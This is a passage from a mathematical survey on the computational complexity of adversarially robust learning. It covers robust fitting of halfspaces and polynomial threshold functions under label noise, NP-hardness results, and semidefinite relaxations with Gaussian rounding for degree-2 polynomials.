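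When the hulls are too close, no halfspace has zero robust training error, and the usual fallback is to minimize the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), which grows with the size of a violation. Suppose an adversary has a total budget c to divide among all the training examples. Moving one example by a distance r raises its hinge loss by at most r‖w‖⋆, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖⋆. If the halfspace misclassifies at least one example, the adversary can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on that example. On data that no halfspace can separate, minimizing the worst-case hinge loss is therefore the same as minimizing the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty c‖w‖⋆, which is a regularized support vector machine. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor established this kind of equivalence in 2009, and Awasthi and colleagues note that such results also gave a new way to derive standard generalization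 bounds for support vector machines. The equivalence does not show that a support vector machine minimizes the robust training error, because the adversary shares one budget across the data set and the hinge loss measures the size of violations rather than their number.

### Perturbation sets of any shape

The linear program works because a single number, the dual norm, accounts for every perturbation in the ball. Montasser, Goel and colleagues ask what can replace it when the perturbation sets have other shapes, such as all small rotations and shifts of an image. They first observe that if a halfspace labels all of U(x) correctly, it also labels the convex hull of U(x) correctly, so one can treat every perturbation set as convex.

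If U(x) is a short list of points, the linear program needs one constraint for each point. For an infinite set, the method requires a separation oracle, a procedure that takes x and another point z and either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane with z on one side and all of U(x) on the other. For a max-norm ball, the oracle compares z with x coordinate by coordinate. For example, if z₃ is larger than x₃ + δ, a hyperplane at a fixed value of the third coordinate separates z from the ball.

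The ellipsoid method uses such an oracle to find a point in a convex set or show that the set is empty. It starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain any solution and checks whether the ellipsoid's centre is in the set. If it isn't, the oracle's hyperplane rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the rest in an ellipsoid of smaller volume. With n coordinates and solutions that take B bits to write down, about n²B queries are enough.

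Montasser and colleagues apply this method at two levels. Given a candidate w and a training example (x, y), the inner search looks for a perturbed point z in U(x) that w mislabels. Such points form the intersection of U(x) with the half-space where w gives the wrong label. This intersection is convex, and the oracle for U(x) plus a check of the sign of w·z gives a separation oracle for it. The search either finds such a z or proves that w is robust on the example.

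The outer search is over w. A robust w must satisfy y(w·z) > 0 for every perturbed point z. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in w, so the robust halfspaces form a convex set. At each step, the algorithm runs the inner search on all m examples with the current centre as w. If it finds no mistake, w is robust. If it finds a mistake z, then y(w·z) ≤ 0 for the current w but y(w·z) > 0 for every robust w, so z defines the hyperplane for the next cut. If the data are robustly realizable and the oracle is fast, the algorithm finds a robust halfspace in time polynomial in m, n and B.

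Like adversarial training, the outer search attacks the current classifier and corrects it. But the inner search always finds a mistake if one exists, and each mistake it finds shrinks the remaining search region by a guaranteed amount. Adversarial training for neural networks generally guarantees neither. The method also works for halfspaces in transformed coordinates, including the monomials in which a polynomial is linear, but only if there is a fast oracle for the convex hull of the transformed perturbation set.

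The paper also proves a partial converse. If a fast procedure can compute the robust loss of any halfspace on an example (x, y), it can be used to build a fast approximate separation oracle for U(x). For a given x, the procedure can check whether a halfspace outputs + on all of U(x). The ellipsoid method uses repeated checks of this kind to search for a halfspace that outputs + on U(x) and − on a chosen point z. If it finds one, that halfspace separates z from U(x) up to a small tolerance. If it finds none, z must be in U(x) or very close to it.

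This makes the oracle necessary for evaluating halfspaces, but not necessarily for finding a robust one. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm that outputs a robust halfspace without being able to evaluate the robust loss of arbitrary candidates. Such an algorithm would be of limited practical use, though, because nobody could check its output by the same means.

### Labels with random errors

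These algorithms depend on realizability. A few wrong labels can make the two convex hulls overlap, and solving the linear program then shows only that no solution exists. The difficulty of the problem depends on how the wrong labels arise.

In random classification noise, the mildest noise model, a halfspace that is robust at budget δ labels all the inputs, and each label is then flipped independently with the same probability η < ½. Even the original halfspace has an expected robust error of η on the noisy data, since every flipped label counts as a mistake. The aim is therefore a robust error of at most η + ε.

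The hinge loss copes badly with this noise. An example far from the boundary with a flipped label has a very large loss, so a few such examples can pull the boundary out of place. Montasser and colleagues use a modified loss instead. For s = y(w·x) and ‖w‖⋆ ≤ 1, it is

φ(s) = (1 − λ)(1 − s/δ) if s ≤ δ, and λ(1 − s/δ) if s > δ.

At λ = 0 this is the hinge loss, rescaled so that it vanishes at margin δ. With a positive λ, correctly labelled examples beyond the margin have a small negative loss. With λ chosen just above η, the expected loss at a point that w classifies in agreement with the original halfspace, and with a margin above δ, changes with distance at a rate of only (η − λ)/δ, which is almost zero. The gains from correct labels nearly offset the losses from flipped ones, so far-away points no longer distort the fit.

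The modified loss is convex in w, so a gradient method can minimize it. If the inputs have norm at most 1, the method finds a halfspace with robust error at most η + ε at budget δ/2, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − 2η). The guarantee extends to a budget of (1 − c)δ for any constant c > 0, and holds for every p-norm, including the max norm. The problem therefore remains tractable under random noise, at a slightly smaller budget.

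Massart noise is a harder model, in which each point can have its own flip probability, up to a maximum of η. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gives a fast proper algorithm for it under a Euclidean margin δ. The algorithm updates w one example at a time and divides each update by |w·x| + δ, so examples near the current boundary have the most influence. It needs about 1/(δε)² examples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best known figure for random noise. Earlier proper algorithms for Massart noise needed about 1/(δ⁴ε³). With clean labels, the number of examples needed is of order 1/(δ²ε), according to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025).

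However, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove the η + ε bound for ordinary error, not robust error. They assume a margin for the original halfspace but do not guarantee one for the learned halfspace. Ordinary and robust error can differ even without noise. In the three-point example, the halfspace sgn(0.8 − x₂) has no ordinary error, but the point (0, 1) is only 0.2 from its boundary.

### Labels with arbitrary errors

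In the agnostic setting, the labels need not come from a halfspace. Let OPT be the smallest robust error of any halfspace at budget δ. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) recounts an earlier proof that it is NP-hard for a proper learner to guarantee even an ordinary error of OPT + ε in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

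Minimizing robust training error over halfspaces is therefore intractable when no halfspace can reach zero. The matching algorithm, however, quickly finds the minimum over arbitrary functions.

Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore allow the learner an error of up to α·OPT + ε for some α > 1, and require this only at the slightly smaller budget (1 − ν)δ. They also assume that inputs have norm at most 1, so δ is the budget relative to the scale of the data.

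Their 2019 algorithm handles the Euclidean norm with α = 1.01. It starts from w = 0 and collects the examples on which the current w has too small a margin. If there are too many, the best halfspace must differ from w along one of the main directions in which these examples vary. The algorithm tries a fine grid of corrections along these directions. A correct guess brings w closer to the best halfspace by a guaranteed amount, so the algorithm has to guess along on the order of 1/δ² directions. Trying every combination takes time exponential in about 1/δ², but only polynomial in n and 1/ε.

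A simpler algorithm followed a year later. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, start from an online learner, which sees examples one at a time and updates its halfspace as it goes. Suppose that on any sequence that some halfspace fits robustly at budget δ, the online learner makes at most M robust mistakes at the smaller budget. The algorithm builds up a list of examples as follows:

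1. Run the online learner on the current list, which is empty at first, to get a halfspace.
2. Collect the training examples on which this halfspace makes a robust mistake at the smaller budget. If there are none, return the halfspace.
3. Otherwise, toss a coin, and either return the halfspace or add one of these examples, chosen at random, to the list and go back to step 1. After M + 1 additions, stop and return the current halfspace.

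A training example is bad if the best halfspace makes a robust mistake on it, and good otherwise. If the current halfspace has an error above (1 + τ)·OPT, it fails on more examples than there are bad ones, so an example drawn at random from its failures is good with probability at least τ/2 (for τ up to 1). The best halfspace robustly fits any list of good examples, so the online learner makes at most M mistakes on such a list. If every draw is good and the coin does not end the run too early, the algorithm reaches a halfspace with an error of at most (1 + τ)·OPT. A run succeeds with probability at least (τ/4)^(M + 1), so the algorithm does about (1/τ)^O(M) runs and keeps the best result.

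When the data are robustly realizable, there are no bad examples, so every draw is good and a single run of at most M + 1 additions is enough without the coin toss. The exponential running time comes entirely from not knowing which labels to ignore.

The max norm takes longer because its bound M grows with the number of coordinates n. M is of order log n/(ν²δ²) for the max norm and 1/(ν²δ²) for the Euclidean norm. Some dependence on n is unavoidable for the max norm. Suppose that all coordinates are +1 or −1 and that the label always equals one unknown coordinate. The halfspace given by the sign of this coordinate has a max-norm margin of 1, the largest possible. But in every round, an opponent can present an input on which the remaining candidate coordinates are evenly split, then announce the label that the learner did not predict. The learner makes about log₂ n mistakes before only one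 candidate is left. These inputs have Euclidean length √n, so scaling them to length 1 shrinks the Euclidean margin to 1/√n, and the bound of order 1/δ² then allows about n mistakes.

A factor of log n in M becomes a power of n in the running time, because 2^(log₂ n) = n. The table compares the two norms when α is a constant slightly above 1 and ν is a small constant. In the table, poly means some fixed polynomial.

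| Norm | Running time of the 2020 algorithm | Running times ruled out for proper learners | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2^O(1/δ²) · poly(n/ε) | 2^((1/δ)^c) · poly(n/ε) for any c below 2 | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Max | n^O(1/δ²) · poly(1/ε) | f(1/δ) · n^o(1/δ²) · poly(1/ε) for any function f | Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis |

Both assumptions concern 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3SAT in less than exponential time. The gap version is that even distinguishing lists that some assignment satisfies from lists in which every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses takes exponential time. Both assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP.

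For a fixed δ, the Euclidean algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, with a degree that does not depend on δ. For the max norm, the degree grows like 1/δ², and the lower bound shows that proper learners cannot avoid this if the gap hypothesis holds. With δ = 0.1 and n = 784, ignoring constants in the exponents, the Euclidean factor 2^(1/δ²) is about 10³⁰ and the max-norm factor n^(1/δ²) is about 10²⁸⁹. Neither is practical, so these results show how the difficulty scales but do not provide usable methods for small budgets.

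The max-norm lower bound is proved by a reduction from Label Cover, the problem of choosing a label for each of k vertices in a graph so that all the labels fit together. Trying all assignments takes time n^O(k), and under the gap hypothesis no algorithm is substantially faster. Diakonikolas and colleagues give each pair of a vertex and a label its own coordinate, and represent an assignment by a w that puts weight 1/k on each chosen pair. They build the training inputs from random signs so that the weights of labels that fit together share a sign and add up, while the others partly cancel. The scores of a perfect assignment are then larger than those of a bad one by a constant factor, and both are of order 1/√k. A proper learner that finds halfspaces with margin δ of about 1/√k can therefore tell the two cases apart. Since k is about 1/δ², a running time of n^o(1/δ²) would solve Label Cover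 in time n^o(k), which contradicts the hypothesis. In earlier reductions, each input involved only a few of the chosen pairs, so the margins were at most of order 1/k, too small to give a bound this strong.

Allowing a larger α makes the problem easier. The 2019 paper gives a Euclidean algorithm whose running time is exponential only in about 1/(αδ)², and the Perceptron runs in polynomial time with α = 1/δ. The Perceptron's guarantee is weak, though. If the best halfspace has a robust error of 1 percent at δ = 0.1, the guarantee allows an ordinary error of 10 percent. For α = 1, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that even a running time of f(1/δ) · poly(n, 1/ε) would give an unexpectedly fast algorithm for finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph.

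The max-norm lower bound applies only when ν is a small constant. In 2020 it was an open question whether a proper learner could be much faster if it only had to be robust at, say, a tenth of the original budget. As of early 2025, Chandrasekaran and colleagues described the best agnostic results for halfspaces with a margin as exponential in 1/δ, 1/ε or both. Newer agnostic algorithms avoid this dependence on the margin by assuming Gaussian inputs. Examples appear in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) and *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026).

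## Polynomial threshold functions: searching for a robust fit

For zero robust training error, halfspaces need the convex hulls of the two classes to be more than 2δ apart, while arbitrary functions need only the training points of opposite classes to be that far apart. Polynomial threshold functions fall between the two, and the separation they need depends on their degree.

### What a higher degree buys

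With no limit on the degree, PTFs do as well as arbitrary functions. If the separation exceeds 2δ, no positive ball meets a negative one, so the function that equals +1 on the positive balls and −1 on the negative balls is continuous on their union. By the Weierstrass approximation theorem, some polynomial stays within ½ of this function on all the balls and therefore has the right sign on each. The theorem does not bound the degree of that polynomial.

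When the degree is fixed, the separation between the classes alone does not determine whether a polynomial threshold function can have zero robust training error. Suppose there is a negative example at (0, 0) and four positive examples at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Under the max norm, the critical budget for arbitrary functions is 1. But no halfspace can label these points correctly, even without an adversary, because the origin is in the convex hull of the positive points.

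Degree-2 PTFs can label the five points correctly, but not robustly for every δ up to 1. Reflecting the plane in either axis or swapping the two coordinates leaves the labelled data unchanged, and combinations of these moves give eight symmetries. If a degree-2 polynomial has the right sign on all five squares, it still does after any of these symmetries is applied, and so does the average of the eight resulting polynomials. Averaging cancels the terms in x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ and gives x₁² and x₂² the same coefficient. So if any degree-2 PTF is robust, one whose boundary is a circle around the origin is too. The circle must enclose the negative square, whose corners are √2·δ from the origin, without cutting into the positive squares, whose nearest points are 2 − δ from the origin. This requires √2·δ < 2 − δ, which means δ must be below about 0.828.

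For even k, the degree-k curve x₁ᵏ + x₂ᵏ = s gets closer to a square as k grows. With a suitable s, it separates the five squares whenever δ < 2/(1 + 2^(1/k)). This limit is 0.914 at degree 4 and 0.965 at degree 10. A polynomial of this form needs degree 36 to be robust at δ = 0.99, although a lower degree might be enough for a different polynomial.

Under the Euclidean norm, the balls are discs, and the circle of radius 1 separates them at every budget below 1. A degree-2 polynomial threshold function therefore does as well as any function on these data. Robust realizability at a fixed degree thus depends on the shape of the perturbation sets as well as the distances between the points.

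### Polynomials as halfspaces in more coordinates

A polynomial is a linear function of its monomials. For two variables and degree 2, let ψ(x) = (1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²). Every polynomial of degree at most 2 has the form a·ψ(x), where the vector a lists its coefficients. Fitting a PTF without an adversary is therefore a linear program. We look for a vector a with

yᵢ (a·ψ(xᵢ)) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

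A polynomial of degree d in n variables has "n + d choose d" coefficients. This number is polynomial in n for any fixed d, but it still grows quickly. For images of 784 pixels, it is 308,505 at degree 2 and about 81 million at degree 3.

This linear program does not account for how close the boundary comes to the training points. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, point out that PTFs, the kind of classifier that polynomial regression returns, can have a constant fraction of inputs within a tiny distance of the boundary. Their footnote gives the example of the sign of a product x₁x₂⋯xₖ, which changes whenever a single coordinate crosses zero. If k = 100 and the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, the coordinate closest to zero is typically about 0.009 from it.

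To make the fit robust, the inequality must hold throughout each ball:

yᵢ (a·ψ(z)) ≥ 1 for every i and every z within δ of xᵢ.

Each z gives one linear inequality in a, so the robust coefficient vectors still form a convex set. But each training example now contributes infinitely many inequalities. Robust optimization deals with constraints of this kind by looking for solutions that remain valid for every value of an uncertain quantity in a given uncertainty set. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, warn that the robust version of a tractable problem may be intractable, depending on the structure of the problem and the shape of the uncertainty set.

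For a halfspace, the dual norm reduces the infinite list of inequalities to one per example. For a polynomial of higher degree, finding the inequality that the current candidate p violates most means minimizing yᵢp(z) over the ball. This is a polynomial optimization problem, and at degree 2 its difficulty depends on the norm.

### Euclidean balls at degree 2

Let p(x) = xᵀAx + b·x + c, where A is symmetric. If the adversary moves the training point xᵢ by u, the value of the polynomial becomes

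p(xᵢ + u) = uᵀAu + (2Axᵢ + b)·u + p(xᵢ).

If the balls are closed, we can adjust and rescale any robust fit so that yᵢp is at least 1 on every ball. We then need yᵢp(xᵢ + u) − 1 ≥ 0 whenever δ² − ‖u‖² ≥ 0.

One way to guarantee this is to find a number λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

yᵢp(xᵢ + u) − 1 ≥ λᵢ(δ² − ‖u‖²) for every u, inside the ball or outside it.

Inside the ball, the right side is at least zero, so the left side must be too. The condition is also necessary, by a classical theorem called the S-lemma. It states that if one quadratic function is non-negative wherever a second one is, and the second is positive somewhere, then such a multiplier exists. Here the second function is δ² − ‖u‖², which is positive at u = 0.

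The difference between the two sides of the inequality is itself a quadratic function of u. It is non-negative everywhere exactly when the following matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v:

```
Mᵢ  =  [ yᵢA + λᵢI             yᵢ(Axᵢ + b/2)         ]
       [ yᵢ(Axᵢ + b/2)ᵀ        yᵢp(xᵢ) − 1 − λᵢδ²    ]
```

The training points and δ are known, so every entry of Mᵢ is linear in the unknowns A, b, c and λᵢ. The search for a robust degree-2 PTF is therefore a semidefinite program, which extends a linear program by allowing constraints that such matrices be positive semidefinite. Each training example adds one matrix with n + 1 rows and one unknown, λᵢ. Standard methods solve such programs to any desired precision in polynomial time. If the program has no solution, no degree-2 PTF is robust at this budget.

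In the five-point example with Euclidean discs and δ = 0.9, one solution is p(x) = 6(x₁² + x₂² − 1), with λ = 6 for the negative example and λ = 22/3 for each positive one. For the negative example, the matrix is diagonal with entries 0, 0 and 0.14, so it is positive semidefinite, which proves that p is at most −1 on the whole disc around the origin.

### Why the max norm is harder

One quadratic inequality describes a Euclidean ball, but a max-norm ball needs n of them, uⱼ² ≤ δ² for each coordinate j. The S-lemma does not extend to several inequalities in general. We can still look for multipliers, one per coordinate. Finding suitable ones proves that the polynomial is robust on the ball, but some robust polynomials have none.

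A fast exact test for max-norm balls is in fact unlikely to exist, because it would solve an NP-hard problem about graphs. Given a graph with n vertices, consider a positive training example at the origin and the polynomial

p(x) = t + (the sum of xⱼxₖ over all edges jk of the graph).

When all the other coordinates are fixed, p is linear in each xⱼ, so the adversary loses nothing by moving every coordinate to +δ or −δ. The choice of signs splits the vertices into two groups. Each edge between the groups lowers p by δ², and each edge within a group raises it by δ². The polynomial is robust at the origin exactly when t is at least δ² times the largest value of (edges between groups) − (edges within groups). Checking this for different values of t would give the largest number of edges that any split can cut, which is NP-hard to compute. Maximizing the difference between the two edge counts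 is a case of quadratic programming (QP), the problem of maximizing a quadratic form with zero diagonal over vectors of +1s and −1s.

Splitting a triangle's three vertices into two groups can cut at most two of its three edges, so the largest difference between the numbers of cut and uncut edges is 2 − 1 = 1. With t = 1.2, the polynomial 1.2 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ is robust at the origin up to δ = √1.2, or about 1.095.

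### Matching the optimum from outside the ball

Awasthi and colleagues get around the hardness by relaxing the budget. Let g(u) = −y·p(x + u), so the adversary wants to make g positive. Their relaxed problem is to find a perturbation û with

g(û) ≥ max { g(u) : ‖u‖∞ ≤ δ } and ‖û‖∞ ≤ γδ.

The algorithm must find a perturbation at least as good as the best one within the budget, but the perturbation it finds may exceed the budget by a factor γ. Approximation algorithms usually stay within the constraint and accept a lower value instead. That would not help here, because a classifier's label depends on the sign of p, and the constant term in g can be any number. A perturbation that achieves 90 percent of the possible change in p may still leave the label unchanged.

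A solution to the relaxed problem gives one of two answers about the training example. If g(û) is positive, then û produces an adversarial example within γδ. If g(û) is negative, then g is negative on the whole ball of radius δ, so no adversarial example exists there. When the closest adversarial example is between δ and γδ away, either answer is possible and correct.

For halfspaces, the adversary's best move can be computed in linear time, so γ = 1. For degree-2 PTFs, Awasthi and colleagues adapt earlier algorithms for QP, using a semidefinite program followed by random rounding. A polynomial centred on a training point usually has a linear term and diagonal terms, which QP lacks.

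### From numbers to vectors and back

Write g(u) = uᵀAu + b·u + c, where A, b and c are now the coefficients of g. The relaxation replaces each number uᵢ with a vector vᵢ and each product of two numbers with an inner product. It also introduces a unit vector v₀ that plays the role of the number 1, so that the linear terms become inner products as well. The resulting vector program is

maximize Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ + Σᵢ bᵢ ⟨vᵢ, v₀⟩ + c

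subject to ‖vᵢ‖² ≤ δ² for i = 1, …, n, and ‖v₀‖² = 1.

Lengths here are Euclidean. Any perturbation u in the original ball gives a valid solution vᵢ = uᵢv₀ with the same value, so the maximum V of the vector program is at least the maximum of g on the ball. If V is negative, the classifier is robust on this example. The program is easy to solve because it involves the vectors only through their inner products, and a matrix is a table of inner products exactly when it is positive semidefinite.

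When V is positive, the algorithm has to turn the vectors back into a perturbation. It first splits each vector into a part along v₀ and a part perpendicular to it:

vᵢ = αᵢv₀ + wᵢ, where αᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, v₀⟩ and wᵢ is perpendicular to v₀.

It then draws a random vector ζ of independent standard Gaussian numbers and sets

ûᵢ = αᵢ + ⟨wᵢ, ζ⟩.

The random part has mean zero, so the expected value of ûᵢ is αᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, v₀⟩. For a product of two coordinates, the cross terms vanish on average, and a property of Gaussian vectors gives E[⟨wᵢ, ζ⟩⟨wⱼ, ζ⟩] = ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. Therefore

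E[ûᵢûⱼ] = αᵢαⱼ + ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩.

This also holds for the diagonal terms, where i = j. Every term of g therefore has the same expected value as the corresponding term of the vector program, and adding them up gives E[g(û)] = V. So on average, the rounded perturbation does at least as well as the best perturbation in the ball.

û may lie slightly outside the ball. Both αᵢ and the length of wᵢ are at most δ, so ûᵢ is a number of size at most δ plus a Gaussian with standard deviation at most δ. The probability that this Gaussian exceeds sδ in size is at most 2e^(−s²/2), which is 2/n³ when s = √(6 ln n). So with probability at least 1 − 2/n², all n coordinates have size at most (1 + √(6 ln n))δ, which is O(√log n)·δ.

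Hypercontractivity, a theorem that applies to low-degree polynomials of Gaussian numbers, implies that g(û) is at least V with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. The theorem is needed because a random quantity can have a high average and still rarely reach it, as with a lottery whose average payout comes mostly from one large prize. Since the chance of a coordinate being too large is 2/n², a single draw meets both requirements with constant probability when n is large. Repeating the draw O(log(1/η)) times reduces the chance of failure to η.

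For the triangle polynomial, the relaxation's best vectors are three vectors of length δ in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Each pair has inner product −δ²/2, so V = 1.5δ² − 1.2. This is negative up to δ = √0.8, about 0.894, and the vector program proves robustness up to that point. The polynomial is in fact robust up to 1.095, but the relaxation cannot prove this for budgets between the two values.

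At δ = 1, for instance, V = 0.3. The rounding step draws three Gaussian numbers that sum to zero. One possible draw is û = (1.3, −1.2, −0.1), where the polynomial equals −0.37. The algorithm has then found an adversarial example at distance 1.3, although none exists within distance 1.

In this example the relaxation overestimates the adversary's best quadratic change by a factor of 1.5 and underestimates the robust radius by a factor of √1.5. For a purely quadratic g, multiplying u by γ multiplies g by γ². Awasthi and colleagues use this to show that a factor γ in the radius corresponds to a factor γ² in the value of QP. The best known polynomial-time algorithm for QP is within a factor O(log n) of the optimum, which corresponds to their factor of √log n in the radius. A substantially better factor would conflict with the hardness results for QP.

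### The search for the polynomial

The rounding algorithm attacks a fixed classifier, but robust ERM also has to find the classifier. Awasthi and colleagues write this search as a convex program whose unknowns are the coefficients of a polynomial p and one number rᵢ for each training example:

yᵢp(xᵢ) > rᵢ for every i,

rᵢ ≥ max { yᵢ(p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ + u)) : ‖u‖∞ ≤ δ } for every i.

The adversary can lower the score of example i by at most rᵢ. The first line requires the unperturbed score to exceed rᵢ, so the score stays positive throughout the ball and any solution has zero robust training error. For each fixed u, both lines are linear in the unknowns, so the solutions form a convex set.

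The ellipsoid method, which also finds robust halfspaces for perturbation sets of any shape, can search this set if it has a way of finding violated constraints. The first line is easy to check. Checking the second exactly is NP-hard, so Awasthi and colleagues run the relaxed maximization instead, with a smaller radius. Each step works as follows:

1. Take the current p and r₁, …, rₘ from the centre of the ellipsoid. If some example violates the first line, use that inequality to cut the ellipsoid.
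2. Otherwise, for each example, run the relaxed maximization on yᵢ(p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ + u)) with radius δ/γ. The algorithm returns a perturbation û of size at most γ·(δ/γ) = δ.
3. If the value at û exceeds rᵢ, use the linear inequality for û to cut the ellipsoid.
4. If this happens for no example, return p.

With this radius, any perturbation found in step 3 is within the original budget δ, so every solution of the convex program satisfies the violated inequality and the cut never removes a solution. If the search in step 2 finds no violation, its guarantee implies that no perturbation of size up to δ/γ lowers the score by more than rᵢ. The returned polynomial then has zero robust training error at budget δ/γ, although it may fail at δ.

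The relaxed maximization is random and can miss a violation, so the algorithm sets its failure probability low enough that a miss is unlikely across all examples and steps. The number of steps depends on the volume of the solution set. If a robust fit's values stay a fixed distance from zero, small changes to its coefficients leave it robust, so the set has positive volume. If the ellipsoid becomes too small to contain such a set, no robust fit exists at budget δ with coefficients in the range searched.

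The same argument works for other classes of PTFs that meet three conditions. The class must contain the sign of every linear combination of its polynomials, with any constant added. It must also contain every shift p(x + b) of each polynomial p, because each training example centres the polynomial at a different point. Finally, there must be a fast algorithm for the relaxed maximization with factor γ. Awasthi and colleagues note that the result extends to other p-norms if the relaxed maximization uses the same norm.

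Semidefinite duality gives a more direct method at degree 2. In the matrix Mᵢ for Euclidean balls, a diagonal matrix of n non-negative multipliers replaces λᵢI, and δ² times their sum replaces λᵢδ². Suitable multipliers exist exactly when the vector program's bound shows that yᵢp is at least 1 on the max-norm ball. A single semidefinite program can therefore solve for the coefficients of p and all mn multipliers together. By the rounding argument, any polynomial that is robust at δ has suitable multipliers at δ/γ after rescaling. So if a robust fit exists at δ, solving the program at the smaller budget δ/γ yields a polynomial that is robust at that budget, without random draws.

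### How much robustness is lost

The method gives γ = 1 for halfspaces and γ = O(√log n) for degree-2 PTFs under the max norm. With the constants from the calculation above, γ is about 7.3 for images of 784 pixels. If some degree-2 PTF is robust on a training set of such images at budget 0.1, the algorithm finds one that is robust at about 0.014. For colour images with 224 × 224 pixels, n is 192 times larger, but γ rises only to about 9.5.

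The exact algorithm for Euclidean balls, a semidefinite program based on the S-lemma, would also give a guarantee for the max norm, but a weaker one. A Euclidean ball of radius δ fits inside the max-norm ball of radius δ, so if a max-norm robust fit exists, the algorithm finds a fit that is robust in the Euclidean sense. The Euclidean ball contains the max-norm ball of radius δ/√n, so that fit is also robust in the max norm at radius δ/√n. This gives γ = √n, which is 28 for 784 pixels.

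These guarantees apply to the training set. Awasthi and colleagues show that, with a polynomial number of examples, the classifier also has small robust error on the distribution, as γ-approximate robust learning requires.

NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Awasthi and colleagues were more reserved about the algorithms than about the hardness results. One noted that the algorithms cover only two degrees and that degree 1 is just a margin problem. Another questioned the requirement that some function in the class have zero robust error, using decision lists as an example. A decision list is a chain of if-then rules on bits. Any two different bit strings are 1 apart under the max norm, so some function is robust on all of them at every budget below ½. But some decision lists, written as halfspaces, need weights that grow exponentially with the number of rules, which makes their margins exponentially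 small. The guarantee for halfspaces then applies only at exponentially small budgets. This is a limitation of the class rather than of the algorithm, because no halfspace does better on the full set of bit strings.

### Degree 3 and above

PTFs of every fixed degree satisfy the first two conditions for the ellipsoid method, but Awasthi and colleagues had no algorithm for the relaxed maximization at degree 3 and above. They explain that the known algorithms for approximately maximizing higher-degree polynomials work only for homogeneous polynomials, in which every term has the same degree. A homogeneous polynomial usually stops being homogeneous when we centre it on a training point. For example, x₁³ centred at 1 becomes u₁³ + 3u₁² + 3u₁ + 1.

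When g is homogeneous, we can make up for a shortfall in its value by increasing the radius. If g has degree 3 and û achieves a fraction 1/ρ of the maximum, then multiplying û by ρ^(1/3) multiplies g(û) by ρ and reaches the maximum. If g has terms of different degrees, scaling up û changes them by different factors, and the total may even fall if a cubic term and a quadratic term have opposite signs.

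The Gaussian rounding also fails for cubic polynomials. It works at degree 2 because the inner products of the vectors determine the expected value of every product ûᵢûⱼ. A cubic polynomial also contains products of three coordinates, and the vector program has no separate unknowns for them. For example, if every αᵢ is zero, the expected value of ûᵢûⱼûₖ is zero for a Gaussian vector, whatever value the product takes at the adversary's best perturbation.

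Stronger relaxations have an unknown for each product of three or more coordinates, but their solutions are much harder to round. In *New SDP Roundings and Certifiable Approximation for Cubic Optimization*, Hsieh, Kothari and colleagues (2023) describe even the cubic case as scarcely understood. Their polynomial-time algorithm maximizes homogeneous cubic polynomials over vectors of +1s and −1s, and over the Euclidean sphere, to within a factor O(√(n/log n)). Maximizing a homogeneous quadratic polynomial over the sphere, by comparison, only takes computing the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. For cubic polynomials whose terms each involve three different variables, the scaling argument would turn their result into a relaxed maximization under the max norm with γ of order (n/log n)^(1/6). This γ grows as a power of n, so it is eventually much worse than √log n, and the result covers only homogeneous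 polynomials.

Hsieh and colleagues ran into the problem of mixed degrees when they applied their method to 3SAT. The share of clauses that an assignment satisfies is 7/8 plus a cubic polynomial with lower-degree terms, and maximizing the cubic part alone does not work. They solved this by adding constraints that hold when some assignment satisfies every clause. A polynomial centred on an arbitrary training point has no comparable structure to exploit.

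Even degrees above 2 present a further difficulty, because an attack on a PTF needs a value with a particular sign. Replacing u with −u reverses the sign of a homogeneous polynomial of odd degree, so finding a large absolute value is enough in that case, but the sign stays the same when the degree is even. Hsieh and colleagues can approximate the largest absolute value at any degree, but they leave approximating the largest value itself open for even degrees.

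The question was still open a year after the original paper. Dutta (2020) listed it among the problems for future work in *Learning under Adversarial Resilience* and gave the same explanation. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes the computational side of robust learning as less understood than the statistical side.

*Super Non-singular Decompositions of Polynomials* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for learning PTFs of any fixed degree when the inputs are Gaussian and an adversary has corrupted a fraction opt of the training examples. The algorithm's error is O(opt^(1 − c)) for any chosen constant c > 0. This guarantee covers poisoned training data but not perturbations of new inputs.

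Lange and colleagues do address perturbations of inputs, under the Euclidean norm. They observe that finding the largest and smallest values of a polynomial on a Euclidean ball is also NP-hard in the worst case, so the S-lemma's advantage at degree 2 does not carry over to all degrees. They instead search for a polynomial Q(x, a), where the extra coordinate a is the radius of a ball around x. The classifier comes from Q(x, 0), while Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) serve as upper and lower bounds on the values of Q(·, 0) within distance r of x.

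To make these bounds valid, they require Q to increase at least as fast in a as it can in any direction of x:

‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

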